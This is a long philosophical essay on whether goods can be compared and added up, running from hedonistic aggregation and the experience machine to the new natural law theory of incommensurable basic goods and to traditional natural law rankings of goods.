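Suppose that two options affect only Anna and Ben. Option one gives Anna a pleasure of intensity 4 for 3 hours and Ben a pleasure of intensity 2 for 5 hours. Option two gives Anna a pleasure of intensity 7 for 3 hours, while Ben spends his 5 hours feeling neither pleasure nor pain. Multiplying intensity by hours gives:

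- Option one: (4 × 3) + (2 × 5) = 22
- Option two: (7 × 3) + (0 × 5) = 21

Option one is better by one unit, and we never had to compare pleasure with anything else. But the verdict depends on several assumptions that don't follow from there being only one good.

**A shared unit.** If each of Ben's units is worth only 0.8 of Anna's, option one falls to 12 + 8 = 20 and option two is better, as it is at any figure below 0.9. The 0.8 could be a correction to the measurements, meaning that a feeling Ben rates at 2 would be 1.6 on Anna's scale, or it could mean that Ben's pleasure matters less than Anna's. Bentham's formula that everybody counts for one rules out the second reading but doesn't help find the right correction. Bentham seems to have been aware of the problem. According to Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, he compared adding different people's utilities to adding apples to pears,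 and called the assumption that they add up a "fictitious postulatum".

The economist John Harsanyi later defended the assumption. He pointed out that people compare others' enjoyment all the time, for example when deciding which of two friends would enjoy a spare opera ticket more. He then imagined an impartial observer who chooses consistently among risky prospects for a whole society and considers only its citizens' preferences. As Binmore explains, such an observer must maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. But the weights express how the observer thinks the citizens' scales should be matched, so the 0.8 comes from the observer's judgement and not from the pleasures alone.

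**Ratios of intensity.** Adding intensities assumes that a pleasure of intensity 4 is twice as intense as one of intensity 2. If the numbers only ranked the pleasures, we could replace 7 with 8, and option two would win by 24 to 22. Sidgwick suggests that the ratios might be understood through duration. If one pleasure is more intense than another by a definite ratio, the weaker one could balance the stronger by lasting long enough without fading. So a pleasure of intensity 4 is twice as intense as one of intensity 2 if one hour of the first is worth two hours of the second. This works only if the person's trade-offs are consistent, so that three hours of the first are also worth six hours of the second.

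Sidgwick didn't rule out that the smallest amount of one pleasure might outweigh any amount of another, though he thought everyday reasoning assumes that this never happens. If it did happen, hedonists could simplify their sums by ignoring the lesser kind. But one kind of pleasure would then have lexical priority over another within a single good, and even a hedonist would have no common unit for all pleasures.

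**A zero.** Pains have to count as negative pleasures, with a neutral feeling, Sidgwick's "hedonistic zero", in between. Where the zero falls matters when two options contain different amounts of conscious life. Suppose that Ben would be in dreamless sleep under option two, and that the feeling we have been calling 1 is really the neutral one. The intensities are then 3, 1 and 6, so option one gets 9 + 5 = 14 and option two gets 18.

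**Adding as the right way to combine.** Suppose option two gave Anna 23 units and Ben still got none. A simple sum would favour it. Sidgwick saw that the greatest-happiness principle doesn't specify how to distribute a given total, and added a principle of equality to choose between options with equal totals. But a hedonist could let distribution affect the ranking even when totals differ, for instance by adding the square roots of each person's pleasure, so that gains count for more when they go to people who have less. Option one would then score about 6.6 and option two about 4.8, and pleasure would still be the only thing that makes anyone's life good.

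The same choice arises when the number of people can vary. Ten people with 5 units each have a total of 50, and twenty people with 3 units each have a total of 60 but a lower average. Sidgwick prefers the larger total, and remarks that the followers of the economist Thomas Malthus often seemed to assume that the higher average is better. Both views are consistent with the claim that only pleasure is good.

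Sidgwick admits that there is little evidence for some of these assumptions. He calls the comparability of pleasures and pains in quantity the "first and most fundamental assumption" of hedonism, and thinks it would be mathematically absurd to try to maximize a sum without it. Yet he grants that no observation could confirm that every pleasure has a definite degree. We usually have to compare pleasures in imagination, and always in some mood that may favour one kind over another. The best we can do is average many estimates made in different moods. That may be good enough in practice, but Sidgwick still relies on reflective judgement, much as Stocker and Griffin do.

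### Why these goods, and why this one

Monists also claim that their theory explains why things are good, while a pluralist's list does not. Griffin's list, for example, includes accomplishment and autonomy but not virtue or self-respect. As Heathwood sets out the difficulty, if nothing explains why these items are on the list, the theory leaves unexplained something that seems to need explaining. If something does explain it, the listed goods must share a feature that the others lack. But then that feature looks like the one thing that makes them all good, and the theory has become a form of monism.

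A pluralist might answer that the demand for an explanation begs the question, because if goods really are irreducible, there is no further explanation to give. Heathwood thinks the monist can reply that, other things being equal, a theory is more likely to be true if it leaves less unexplained. The pluralist can say that other things are not equal, because a list of goods fits our judgements about good lives better, but in saying so the pluralist concedes that the lack of an explanation counts against the list.

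The pluralist can give a better answer by asking the hedonist why pleasure, rather than knowledge or friendship, is the one good. "Because it is pleasant" only repeats the claim. Heathwood concludes that if this question is just as reasonable to ask about one good as about several, the argument for monism fails. The monist still has fewer unexplained items. But a theory on which only knowledge is good would be just as simple as hedonism, and hardly anyone thinks that makes it equally plausible.

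A hedonist might try to answer the question with Peter Railton's idea that what is good for a person must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. It is hard to see how anyone could be completely indifferent to their own pleasure, whereas some people are indifferent to knowledge. Heathwood agrees that this idea counts against pluralism about what is good for a person. But it seems to support the view that what is good for people is getting what they want, and people want many things besides pleasure.

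### The experience machine

In Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment, we can spend the rest of our lives attached to a machine that gives us convincing and very pleasant illusions. Some people judge that this life would be more pleasant than an ordinary one but not as good. If they are right, pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life good.

John Finnis uses the example in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) to deny that pleasure is the point of everything people do. He argues that people want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just to have the experience of it. This fits his view that knowledge, friendship and the other basic human goods each have a point of their own, and that the pleasure they bring is only one aspect of them.

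The example supports the claim that there are several goods, but not the claim that they can't be compared. Someone who turns down the machine because the life it offers would be worse has ranked a less pleasant real life above a very pleasant life of illusion. If pleasure and contact with reality were incomparable, we would expect people to be unable to settle the choice on its merits.

One monist answer is to replace hedonism with the theory that the satisfaction of desire is the only good. Heathwood points out that people on the machine get less of what they want, because they want real friends and real achievements, so this theory can explain why the machine life is worse. He notes that some philosophers think the pluralist's overall explanation of such cases is better. A monist who gives this answer also can't use Bentham's sum, because its units were units of pleasure, and now has to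 measure how much it is worth to satisfy a desire for friendship compared with a desire for fame.

Hedonists can instead try to explain the judgement away. Sidgwick discussed a similar preference long before Nozick: a person may choose to know a painful truth rather than half-believe a comfortable fiction. He accepts that the pleasure of knowing doesn't explain this choice, and that the person prefers a relation between their mind and the world, not a state of mind. As evidence, he notes that they would think their preference had been mistaken if the "truth" turned out to be false, which would make no sense if they had only been choosing between two feelings.

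This is very close to what Nozick's example is supposed to show. But Sidgwick thinks that when we "sit down in a cool hour", we can justify caring about truth only by its contribution to the happiness of sentient beings. He adds that people are usually happier if they pursue truth, beauty and virtue for their own sakes, so a hedonist has good reason to encourage them to. More recent hedonists have similarly suggested that we may mistake knowledge for something good in itself because it so reliably brings pleasure. Roger Crisp suggests that believing such things are good in themselves may have been an advantage to our ancestors, even if they aren't.

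As Heathwood warns, explanations like these may debunk every judgement about value, and believing that pleasure is good would surely have been an advantage too. They are also less effective against Nozick's example, because he stipulates that the machine would be more pleasant. The usefulness of caring about truth can explain why people still hesitate, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to. The hedonist is left with Sidgwick's appeal to calm reflection, and many people who reflect calmly still turn the machine down.

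### Whether pleasure is one measurable thing

Even a hedonist who isn't troubled by the experience machine has to show that pleasure comes in amounts. Brentano challenged this idea when he remarked that no multiple of the pleasure of a cigar would measure the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. He thought a strong pleasure is not made up of weaker ones the way a foot is made up of twelve inches. He did not reject adding altogether, since he held that the same joy is better if it lasts an hour than a moment.

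Heathwood doubts that Brentano is right even about the ratios. Part of the absurdity may come from the number 127, which nobody could know to be correct. Sidgwick's comparison of intensity with duration suggests a less absurd question. Suppose the fortieth hour of smoking were as pleasant as the first. If a music lover would give up an hour of Beethoven for forty hours of cigars, but not for thirty-nine, it is fairly natural to say the music is about forty times as pleasant. If no number of hours would be enough, there is no such ratio.

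The music lover may be able to rank the symphony higher even without a ratio, but a ranking is not enough for Bentham's sum. In Anna and Ben's case, if all we know is that 7 is more than 4, we can tell that option two is better for Anna and option one is better for Ben, but we can't add these rankings into a total.

John Stuart Mill goes further than Brentano and holds that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. In *Utilitarianism*, he proposes to find the better of two pleasures by asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, leaving aside any moral duty to prefer it, it is the more desirable. If they also wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying, even though it brings more discontent, it is superior in quality. Mill thinks that people who know both ways of life prefer the one that uses their higher faculties, and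 that hardly anyone would agree to become a contented pig or fool.

Mill's view is awkward for a hedonist. If the judges prefer poetry because it is more pleasant, the difference is one of quantity after all. If they prefer it although it is less pleasant, something besides its pleasantness seems to make it better. Sidgwick draws the second conclusion about anyone who prefers a "nobler" but less pleasant experience. What they prefer, he says, is not the feeling itself but something about the conditions in which it arises. Mill's own explanation fits this quite well, since he puts the judges' choice down mainly to a sense of dignity, and dignity isn't a feature of how poetry feels. (Mill would object that the dissatisfied Socrates is still happier than the contented fool, because happiness is not the same as contentment.)

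Whether Mill remains a monist depends on the role the judges play. Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out two readings. On the first, the judges only help us find out which pleasures are better, and higher and lower pleasures then look like two different goods. On the second, the judges' preference is what makes a pleasure better, so there is one value, being preferred by such judges, and many things have it. The economist Amartya Sen reads Mill in the first way and thinks utility may be more like a list of several numbers than a single number.

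The difficulty lies in saying what pleasure is. One theory is that all pleasures share a single felt quality, which comes in degrees, as sweetness does. If so, the monist could make sense of adding up pleasures, because a total of pleasure would be a total of that feeling. But Sidgwick could not find any such quality across the whole range of pleasures, from bodily comforts to the most refined intellectual ones. It is hard to say what feeling a warm bath and solving a puzzle have in common.

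The other theory is that pleasures are experiences that people want to be having while they are having them. Heathwood has defended a theory of this kind, and thinks it helps explain why it makes sense to ask whether a day contained more pleasure or more pain. How strongly someone wants one experience to continue can be compared with how strongly they want another to stop, even if pleasure and pain do not feel like opposite ends of one scale and are, as Mill thought, quite unlike each other.

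Sidgwick rejected a simple version of this theory, which measures a pleasure by how strongly it moves a person to prolong it. Tickling makes people struggle to get away even when it barely hurts, as is often the case, and exciting pleasures move people more than their pleasantness warrants. Sidgwick therefore defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends, at least implicitly, as desirable or, in comparisons, preferable. The economist Francis Edgeworth adopted much the same definition, "preferable feeling", in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879).

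These theories make it easier to compare pleasures but weaken the monist's argument. If the symphony is a greater pleasure than the cigar because the listener wants or prefers it more, the comparison no longer depends on the two containing different amounts of one ingredient, and they may have nothing in common as feelings. If preferences can rank two such different feelings, it isn't clear why they couldn't also rank friendship and accomplishment, as Griffin thinks informed preferences do. Mill seems to have seen part of this. He asks how anyone could tell which of two pains is more acute except by consulting people who have felt both, so judgements of quantity depend on the same judges as judgements of quality.

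A hedonist can still point to one difference. For Sidgwick, nobody can correct a person about how desirable their present feeling is, merely as a feeling, whereas an informed person's ranking of friendship and accomplishment can be mistaken. But this authority covers only the present moment, so it doesn't extend to comparing this afternoon's pleasure with last week's, and certainly not to comparing Anna's pleasure with Ben's.

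### One good without comparability

Suppose we grant that pleasure is a single good. Chang gives two reasons why its instances might still be incomparable.

Her first reason is that a single value can have qualities as well as amounts, a lesson she draws from Mill. The scores in the earlier example of four days were for enjoyment and understanding, but they could also be for the intensity and depth of four pleasures. If any weight on intensity from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, a pleasure that scores (3, 1) and one that scores (1, 3) are unranked, although both are good only because they are pleasures. Heathwood notes that a hedonist could go further and say that cigars and symphonies each make a life better in their own way, so that there are several kinds of goodness even though pleasure is the only feature that makes things good.

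A strict hedonist can answer that depth matters only to the extent that it makes an experience more pleasant. That would secure comparability, but it relies on a claim about how pleasure contributes value, and a monist can reject that claim. Chang infers that a sophisticated monist form of utilitarianism could allow incomparable options. So finding two incomparable options would not refute every kind of utilitarianism, though many philosophers have thought it would.

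Her second reason is that having more of a value is not always better, even with respect to that value. Saving more lives is always better as far as saving lives goes, but a person can be too friendly. When more isn't always better, being able to compare two amounts doesn't guarantee that we can compare their values. This reason has less force against Bentham, for whom a larger amount of pleasure is always better in itself. If a long party makes life worse, he can attribute that to the pain that follows. But other monists can't assume that their one good is like pleasure in this respect. A theory on which friendship is the only good would have to do more than count friends to explain how a life with a few close friends compares with a life with hundreds of friends.

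So a single good is not enough for comparability, let alone for aggregation, which also requires a unit that means the same for Anna and Ben.

A single good isn't necessary for aggregation either. A pluralist who gives enjoyment and understanding fixed weights can add them up if each has a suitable scale. Tucker raises a good objection to some such sums. If there are two irreducible kinds of goodness, adding their amounts is like adding a person's temperature to their IQ. The result is a number, but it doesn't measure how good anything is. This is a serious problem for a radical pluralist. An ordinary pluralist, however, thinks that enjoyment and understanding share one kind of goodness and adds up how much of it each contributes, so the total does measure goodness.

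Harsanyi's argument doesn't depend on a single good either. The utilities in his sum represent people's preferences among risky prospects, whatever those preferences are for. One citizen might care mostly about comfort and another about scholarship or the health of their children, and the observer would still add up their utilities after matching their scales.

The monist can fairly ask where the pluralist's weights come from, but a hedonist faces the same question about the 0.8 for Ben. Monism does remove the need for a rate of exchange between different goods. The hedonist still needs one between intensity and duration, and another between one person's pleasure and another's.

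## Why new natural law theory says basic goods cannot be ranked

Monists object that pluralists cannot say what the greatest total good is a total of. New natural law theorists accept this and conclude that nobody should aim at such a total. Their theory revises the ethics of the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas. According to Tollefsen's *The New Natural Law Theory*, Germain Grisez began it in the 1960s and developed it with John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and others.

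When new natural law theorists call basic human goods "incommensurable", they usually mean more than that the goods lack a common unit. Shea (2022), in *Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics*, points out that all natural law theorists deny that there is a common unit. New natural law theorists also deny that any basic good is better than, worse than or equal to another, so their claim is about incomparability.

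### Seven basic goods

Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, look for basic goods by asking people why they are doing something, and then why they want that, until the answers run out. Someone may enter a contest in order to win, but wanting to win needs a further reason, such as what they could do with the prize. Someone who goes to the doctor to get better needs no further reason for wanting to be healthy. This method produces seven categories:

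- life, including health, safety and the passing on of life
- knowledge and aesthetic experience
- some degree of excellence in work and play
- harmony with other people, including friendship
- inner peace, or harmony among a person's feelings, judgments and choices
- peace of conscience, or consistency between a person's judgments, choices and behaviour
- harmony with God, the gods or some other more-than-human source of meaning

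Later versions of the list add marriage. Pleasure is not on the list because Grisez and colleagues think that it can move people to act but does not by itself give them a reason to, and that enjoyment is only a part of other goods.

Each of the seven basic goods is irreducible and a basic reason for acting. Grisez and colleagues add that no basic good, considered simply as such, can be "meaningfully said to be better" than another. This is easy to accept if it is only about categories. Mather remarks in *Law-making and Incommensurability* that trying to measure how much goodness there is in the abstract concept of friendship is like trying to measure the number of inches in the abstract concept of a foot. But people choose between particular options, such as an evening of study and an evening with a friend, and one of those evenings might be better even if neither knowledge nor friendship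 is better as such.

### From distinct goods to no ranking

Grisez and colleagues argue that the categories of basic goods are incommensurable. If two basic goods were commensurable, either they would be the same kind of thing, and so not two categories, or both would reduce to something more basic that could measure them, and so neither would be basic.

The argument assumes that basic goods are plural, and it has the same gap as the example of the four days. Two goods can differ in kind, with neither reducible to anything else, and each can still make a life better by some definite amount. Even Mather, who thinks that basic goods are often incommensurable, accepts that irreducible goods don't have to be.

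Grisez and colleagues would deny that their goods contribute to one shared kind of goodness. They say that basic goods of different categories are called "good" only by analogy, a view close to radical pluralism. But they infer this from incommensurability, so they can't also use it to argue for incommensurability. Koons, a natural law theorist who rejects incomparability, adds in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence* that things can be good by analogy and still be comparable.

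Finnis also has an argument about particular options that starts from a plurality of standards rather than of basic goods. In *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning*, Finnis (1990) criticizes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin for thinking that most hard cases have one right answer. Judges assess a possible ruling by how well it fits existing law and by how morally sound it is. Suppose ruling A fits better than B, and B better than C, but C is morally sounder than A. Finnis thinks there is then no sufficient reason to call either A or C legally better. The search for a right answer is like a search for the novel that is both shortest and most romantic.

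Dworkin suggested that judges should set aside rulings that don't fit well enough and choose the soundest of the rest. Finnis replies that Dworkin gives no way to decide how much fit is enough, except by appealing to fit and soundness again. Dworkin later spoke of balancing the two, but Finnis thinks that without a common measure this can only mean bearing everything in mind and choosing.

The conflict between the two standards shows only that neither ruling is better by both. Weighting the standards would rank the rulings, and judges who can't state a weighting may still be able to tell that one ruling is better, as Stocker thinks people can when they compare days.

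Koons considers whether a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow could provide a better argument. We treat each good as a voter who votes for whichever option contains more of that good. Arrow proved that no rule can turn such votes into a complete ranking while meeting several plausible conditions. One condition is that the ranking may depend only on which option has more of each good, not on how much more. Anyone who ranks options by giving weights to goods will reject that condition, because weights apply to amounts. Koons also notes that the theorem would rule out only a complete ranking, not every comparison between different goods.

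Finnis also argues that instances of basic goods are aspects of human persons, and that persons cannot be weighed against one another. The argument would apply even if life were the only good. In a note added later, Finnis calls it "a little too blunt", because one option concerning persons may dominate another. The argument also seems to have no force when someone chooses between two ways of spending their own afternoon.

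### The argument from free choice

The best-known argument for incomparability starts from what it is to choose. For Finnis, a choice is free when nothing but the choosing itself settles which option the person takes. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. To make a free choice guided by reasons, a person must have some reason for each of at least two options.
2. If one option offered all the good of another and more, every reason for the second would also be a reason for the first.
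3. The second option would then lose its rational appeal, and there would be nothing left to choose.
4. So wherever such a choice remains, neither option is greater in good.

Suppose that two savings accounts are identical except that one pays more interest. A customer who sees this has nothing to deliberate about. *Incommensurable Goods, Alternative Possibilities, and the Self-Refutation of the Self-Refutation of Determinism* (Baur 2005) explains that Boyle generalizes from such cases. He argues that if a common standard could measure any two options, people would only have to calculate which offered more and would have no choice to make.

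Defenders of the argument also describe what choosing is like. In a 1976 book on free choice that Koons quotes, Boyle, Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen say that people facing a choice don't yet have priorities that would settle it, and set them by choosing. Finnis adds that the reasons for the chosen option usually seem weightier afterwards. If he is right, people may believe they discovered that one option was better when they made it their priority by choosing it.

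None of the four steps depends on how many basic goods there are. The argument would apply just as well if knowledge were the only basic good and a student had to choose between history and physics.

Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990), in *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*, use the argument against consequentialism, the view that people should choose the option that promises the most good or the least bad. Such a theory has to guide someone who has a real choice, and it has to do so by identifying the greater good. Boyle and colleagues think this is impossible, because if there is a greater good to identify, the person no longer has a choice to make for reasons.

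### Jane's second house

Robert McKim and Peter Simpson objected in 1988 that people can knowingly choose the lesser good. In their example, as Boyle and colleagues report it, a utilitarian named Jane can spend some money on a second house or give it to poor people abroad. She judges that giving it away would do more good, but she buys the house because she wants it.

Boyle and colleagues agree that Jane could do this by following an urge, but their argument is only about choices made for reasons. (They drop Grisez's earlier doubt that anyone can deliberately follow a feeling without finding some reason to do so.) If Jane does have a reason to buy the house, it must offer some benefit that giving the money away does not. Perhaps family holidays there would bring her closer to her husband and children. The two options then offer different benefits, so giving the money away isn't "unqualifiedly"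 the greater good, because an unqualifiedly greater good includes everything the lesser one offers.

McKim and Simpson explain Jane's choice by saying that giving the money away is better from the moral point of view, while buying the house is better from the point of view of her selfishness. Boyle and colleagues reply that if these points of view have no common measure, Jane's options are incommensurable, as they claim. If there is a common measure, McKim and Simpson still have to explain why Jane has any reason to choose the house.

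Perhaps, instead, Jane has some reason to prefer the moral point of view even though it and the selfish one share no common measure. Boyle and colleagues answer that this reason can't be a consequentialist one, since Jane would accept it only if she had already adopted the moral point of view. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks consequentialism can guide every choice, including the choice to be moral. But a consequentialist could say that consequentialism is a theory of what is right, not of how to persuade the selfish to care.

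### Does a greater good have to include the lesser one?

The rejoinder depends on the claim that a greater good includes whatever it is greater than. Boyle and colleagues say this follows from the "very logic of commensuration". The claim is true of the savings accounts, but not of every ranking.

Take the earlier days A and B, which score (3, 1) and (1, 3) for enjoyment and understanding. With a weight of 0.6 on enjoyment, A is worth 2.2 and B is worth 1.8. A is better, but anyone who chooses it gives up two units of understanding, so they still have a reason to choose B. The person has a choice to make even though one option is greater in good. The argument rules out dominance, but it doesn't rule out a weighted ranking. (Finnis notes that one option's dominating all the others is enough to remove the choice. The example suggests that merely ranking above them is not.)

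Boyle and colleagues could object that the weights reduce every good to amounts of a single value. B offers 1.8 units of it and A offers the same 1.8 units plus 0.4 more, so A includes everything that made B worth choosing. That would be right if people had reason to want things only for the amount of value in them. But if we have reason to want the good thing itself, as Heathwood suggests, the reason to choose B is the understanding it offers, and A lacks most of that. New natural lawyers should readily agree, since they think knowledge is a reason for acting that needs no further reason.

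They might still ask how anyone could rationally choose B while knowing that A is better. The choice would be a mistake, but the person could make it for the sake of the understanding. Finnis accepts something similar about morality. He thinks that morality overrides every other standard of choice, but that immoral choices need not be irrational. So on his view, a moral norm can settle what someone should do without removing the appeal of the alternative. A better balance of goods could presumably do the same.

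Even if the argument worked, it would show only that neither option is greater. Koons rules out equality with the premise that the options in all our free choices can't be exactly equal in value. That seems true, but the options could still be on a par, as Chang thinks they are in many hard choices.

Koons also objects that the argument applies only to free choices, and some defenders of free will, such as Robert Kane, think that only a few life-shaping choices are free. He adds that the argument applies to options as the person understands them, so someone might choose freely when one option is better but they don't know which. He also suggests that freedom might lie in what people attend to. Someone who chose A might instead have dwelt on the merits of B until B seemed better.

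Koons also argues that free choice could be common even if every outcome could be ranked. Anyone deliberating has to decide when to stop, and this is always a gamble, because more thought might turn up something new. A ranking of outcomes alone doesn't settle most gambles, so people would often have a free choice about whether to keep thinking.

The argument's first step, that a free choice requires alternatives, is also controversial. In a well-known example by Harry Frankfurt, Black wants Jones to do something and will manipulate Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones seems responsible for the act even though he could not have done otherwise. Boyle replies that Jones must at least believe he has alternatives. Baur thinks this begs the question, because Frankfurt denies that responsibility requires alternatives,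 real or imagined. But Baur still rejects Frankfurt's example, because if nothing determines Jones's choice in advance, Black can't know what it will be until it is too late to intervene.

### The beach and the mountains

Grisez and colleagues admit that they had sometimes confused two claims. The first is that the *categories* of basic good, such as friendship and knowledge, are incommensurable. The second is that the particular *options* people choose between are incommensurable, which they think can be true even when both options serve the same good. For example, someone with only one set of reasons for taking a holiday may have to choose between the beach and the mountains. Each has some appeal that the other lacks, so neither serves those reasons better in every respect. Finnis makes the same claim in his own work.

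Boyle took up both claims in a 2002 paper, *Free Choice, Incomparably Valuable Options, and Incommensurable Categories of Good*, whose title names them separately. Tollefsen cites it as part of the recent work that made incommensurability central to the defence of free choice. If the argument is sound, free choice requires incomparable options, whether or not they belong to different categories of good.

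On this view, incomparability doesn't require a plurality of basic goods. With only one basic good, there would be no categories to compare, but the two holidays could still be incomparable. Chang reaches a similar conclusion about pleasures that differ in quality. Different categories don't guarantee incomparable options either, since one option may still dominate another.

The holiday example shows only that neither option dominates the other, because Grisez and colleagues call options incommensurable when each has some appeal the other lacks. Someone who loves walking and burns easily might still have a better holiday in the mountains, even if they missed the sea. Tollefsen similarly explains the incommensurability of the basic goods by saying that none of them offers "all the good of another plus more".

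Other statements of the view go much further. Koons quotes Robert George, another member of the school, as saying that there is no objective standard for weighing basic values or their instances against each other. The holiday example doesn't support this claim. Koons also points out that if any difference between two kinds of holiday were enough to make them incomparable, almost nothing would be comparable.

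### Choosing without a ranking

Koons notes that new natural lawyers allow feelings, past commitments and moral norms to settle a choice, so on their view people don't have to choose at random. They also allow one good to take priority because another depends on it. For example, someone might put survival before a moment of beauty because they have to be alive to enjoy any beauty later.

Finnis appeals to feelings to explain how people apply the Golden Rule. To avoid imposing burdens on others that I would not accept myself, I have to know which burdens I would find too great to accept, and Finnis thinks I can know this only from how I feel about them. A community can settle such questions by custom and law. Ours accepts the risks of driving faster than ten miles an hour. Finnis thinks reason gives no ground for criticizing a community that limited itself to ten and accepted the disadvantages,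 but we can criticize a driver who goes sixty and then complains that someone else was driving faster than ten.

Koons objects that feelings are only evidence of reasons, and that feelings conflict. The option that attracts someone most now may not be the one that would please them most later, or the one they would regret least. Commitments don't settle the choice either, since Finnis accepts that people may change their priorities. These are serious problems for the idea that feelings and commitments can make one option the rational choice. They are less serious for Finnis's account of the Golden Rule, which needs feelings only to give people a standard to apply to everyone alike.

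### The norm against intentional damage

New natural lawyers hold that it is always wrong to choose to destroy or damage a basic good in any person, either as an end or as a means. The norm covers only intended damage, because every choice fails to promote some goods and many choices have harmful side effects. It forbids killing an innocent person even to save several others.

Incomparability supports this norm by ruling out one justification for breaking it. Finnis argues that a basic good always gives people a reason not to destroy or damage any instance of it, and that they could justifiably set that reason aside only if they had a rationally preferable reason for the act. If the goods at stake are incomparable, no such reason exists, and only feelings could lead someone to go ahead. So someone who kills one person to save five can't justify the killing by saying that it served a greater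 good.

Finnis similarly concludes, in a passage Koons quotes, that it is "senseless" to tell people to maximize net good, because "good" has no definite meaning that would make the calculation possible.

But the lives of the five also give the agent a reason, and if the goods are incomparable, the reason not to kill is not preferable to the reason to save. The killing would then be permissible under the weaker rule, which allows any option that no other option beats. Finnis avoids this result by requiring a preferable reason from the person who intends the damage, and not from the person who lets the five die. Many people would accept that asymmetry, but it is a further moral premise that doesn't follow from incomparability or the plurality of goods.

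Finnis also needs the goods to be incomparable in the strong sense. Saving the five doesn't include the life of the one, so neither outcome dominates the other. But a weighted ranking could still make saving the five better overall, and the killer could again use that as an excuse. The argument from free choice doesn't rule out such a ranking.

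## Natural law theories that do rank the goods

New natural lawyers hold that a killer cannot excuse the killing by appeal to a greater good, because the basic goods cannot be ranked. Most of the natural law tradition did rank them. Classical and new natural lawyers agree that the goods share no common unit and, according to Shea (2023), that no basic good contains a greater quantity of goodness than another. They disagree about whether one good can still be better than another. In *Value Incommensurability in Natural Law Ethics*, Shea criticizes the leading arguments for incomparability and concludes that natural law ethics needs only the claim that the goods lack a common unit.

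### Powers, purposes and circumstances

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics*, Aquinas held that what is good for us is whatever perfects us, given our nature. Human beings can grow, perceive and reason, and different goods fulfil different powers. Many Thomists rank the goods by ranking the powers, and usually put the knowledge that fulfils reason at the top.

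Koons extends this order to everything that exists, ranking living things above lifeless ones, sensing above mere growth, thinking above sensing, and sharing in the life of God above any natural life. Scientific knowledge does for the intellect what seeing and hearing do for an animal. Because the intellect is higher than the senses, Koons concludes that scientific knowledge is better than perception, although the two are called "good" only by analogy.

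Taken literally, a fixed ranking of whole categories of goods is a very strong claim. On one of Koons's definitions, one good outranks another in the abstract if, whenever only those two are at stake, the rational choice is the option with more of the first. This is lexical priority, so if knowledge outranked health in this way, it would be rational to accept a year of illness for an extra minute of geometry. Koons thinks harmony with God does outrank every other good in this way. He also defines a weaker relation, between a particular degree of one good and a particular degree of another, and thinks this relation is more likely to give a complete order.

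McInerny (2003), in *Hierarchy and Direction for Choice*, ranks one good above another when the second is pursued for the sake of the first. In Aristotle's example, people make bridles for the sake of riding, so riding is more desirable, and it determines what makes a bridle good. A good can be worth having for itself and still serve a higher one, as when someone who loves golf plays in a charity tournament. The higher good then determines whether and how to pursue the lower one.

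The difficulty is that goods often serve each other. Family life makes philosophy possible, and a philosopher's salary supports a family. McInerny answers that philosophy serves the family only in its role as a job, while family life serves philosophy in its role as the pursuit of truth. This distinction avoids a circle, but it doesn't show which good is higher. Play refreshes people for work, but few would conclude from this that work is the better good.

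Grisez complained that traditional theories turn all the goods of this life into instruments of religion. White tries to avoid this in *Truthfulness, the Common Good, and the Hierarchy of Goods* by ranking goods by how widely people can share them, from a person's own life as a whole, through friendship and society, to God. On White's view, the desire for a wider good includes the narrower desires and perfects them, so the narrower goods are not mere means.

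Other rankings depend on the circumstances. In *Estructura y contenido del bien*, Oderberg treats religion as first among equals but otherwise thinks no basic good is more important than another, because people need all of them to flourish. He resolves particular conflicts with three principles: things give way to persons, useful goods to necessary ones, and less urgent needs to more urgent ones. A starving person may take bread from someone who has enough to eat. But a parent may not take 100 euros that someone else planned to spend on a garden and use it to buy Christmas presents, even if the children will be upset without them. These verdicts don't amount to a general ranking of life and property. Berlin similarly thought that people can settle a conflict between liberty and security without ranking the two in general.

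### Hospital or dinner

Shea defends comparability without choosing among these kinds of order. His covering value is human flourishing, and he claims only partial comparability, meaning that some instances of different goods can be compared. He thinks the rankings are objective because they don't depend solely on what a person wants or has planned. They hold other things being equal, so a good that usually matters more can sometimes give way. Koons defends a similar view, which he calls limited comparability. New natural lawyers hold that instances of different goods can never be ranked by their value alone, so one clear counterexample would refute them.

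Shea first argues that people make such comparisons all the time and that some are plainly right. Suppose someone with a sudden, life-threatening illness can either go to hospital or go out to dinner with a friend. Shea thinks protecting their health is objectively more important, because life is a precondition of every other good and the friendship can survive a missed dinner.

But those two facts also give new natural lawyers a reply. A patient who recovers can have dinner with the friend next month, while one who skips the hospital may lose both life and friendship. Going to hospital may therefore be better for friendship as well as for health, so nobody has to rank the two goods. The same is true of Oderberg's example of amputating a leg to save a life, which Shea also uses, because the patient would lose the use of the leg either way.

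Some of Shea's other examples are harder to explain away. Making up with a former best friend adds more to a person's life than reading the day's news does. Shea also imagines a villain who makes someone choose between two injuries. One would leave them unable to use language, form memories or interact meaningfully with other people, and the other would leave them unable to walk or see. Most people would choose the second, and Shea infers that psychological flourishing normally matters more than physical flourishing. Dependence may explain part of this judgement too, because the first injury would also ruin friendship and work, but it doesn't explain the newspaper example.

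That example fits the pattern of Mozart and Talentlessi, in which an outstanding instance of one thing ranks above a feeble instance of another. Koons suggests that the outstanding instance "subsumes" the feeble one, so that an excellent painter already has the value of mediocre singing in a virtual form. This is hard to believe, since the painter still can't sing. But we can be confident of the ranking without accepting his explanation.

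### Whether these rankings are about value

New natural lawyers can agree that the old friend comes before the newspaper without accepting that one good is better than the other. Grisez and colleagues think morality sets some "natural priorities" among a person's interests. Children can't survive without a family, for example, so obeying their parents' legitimate commands should come before anything else they want to do. Religion also has a special place, because on their view anyone who chooses what is right is in harmony with the source of meaning and value. They think the order in both cases comes from moral truth, not from one good being superior.

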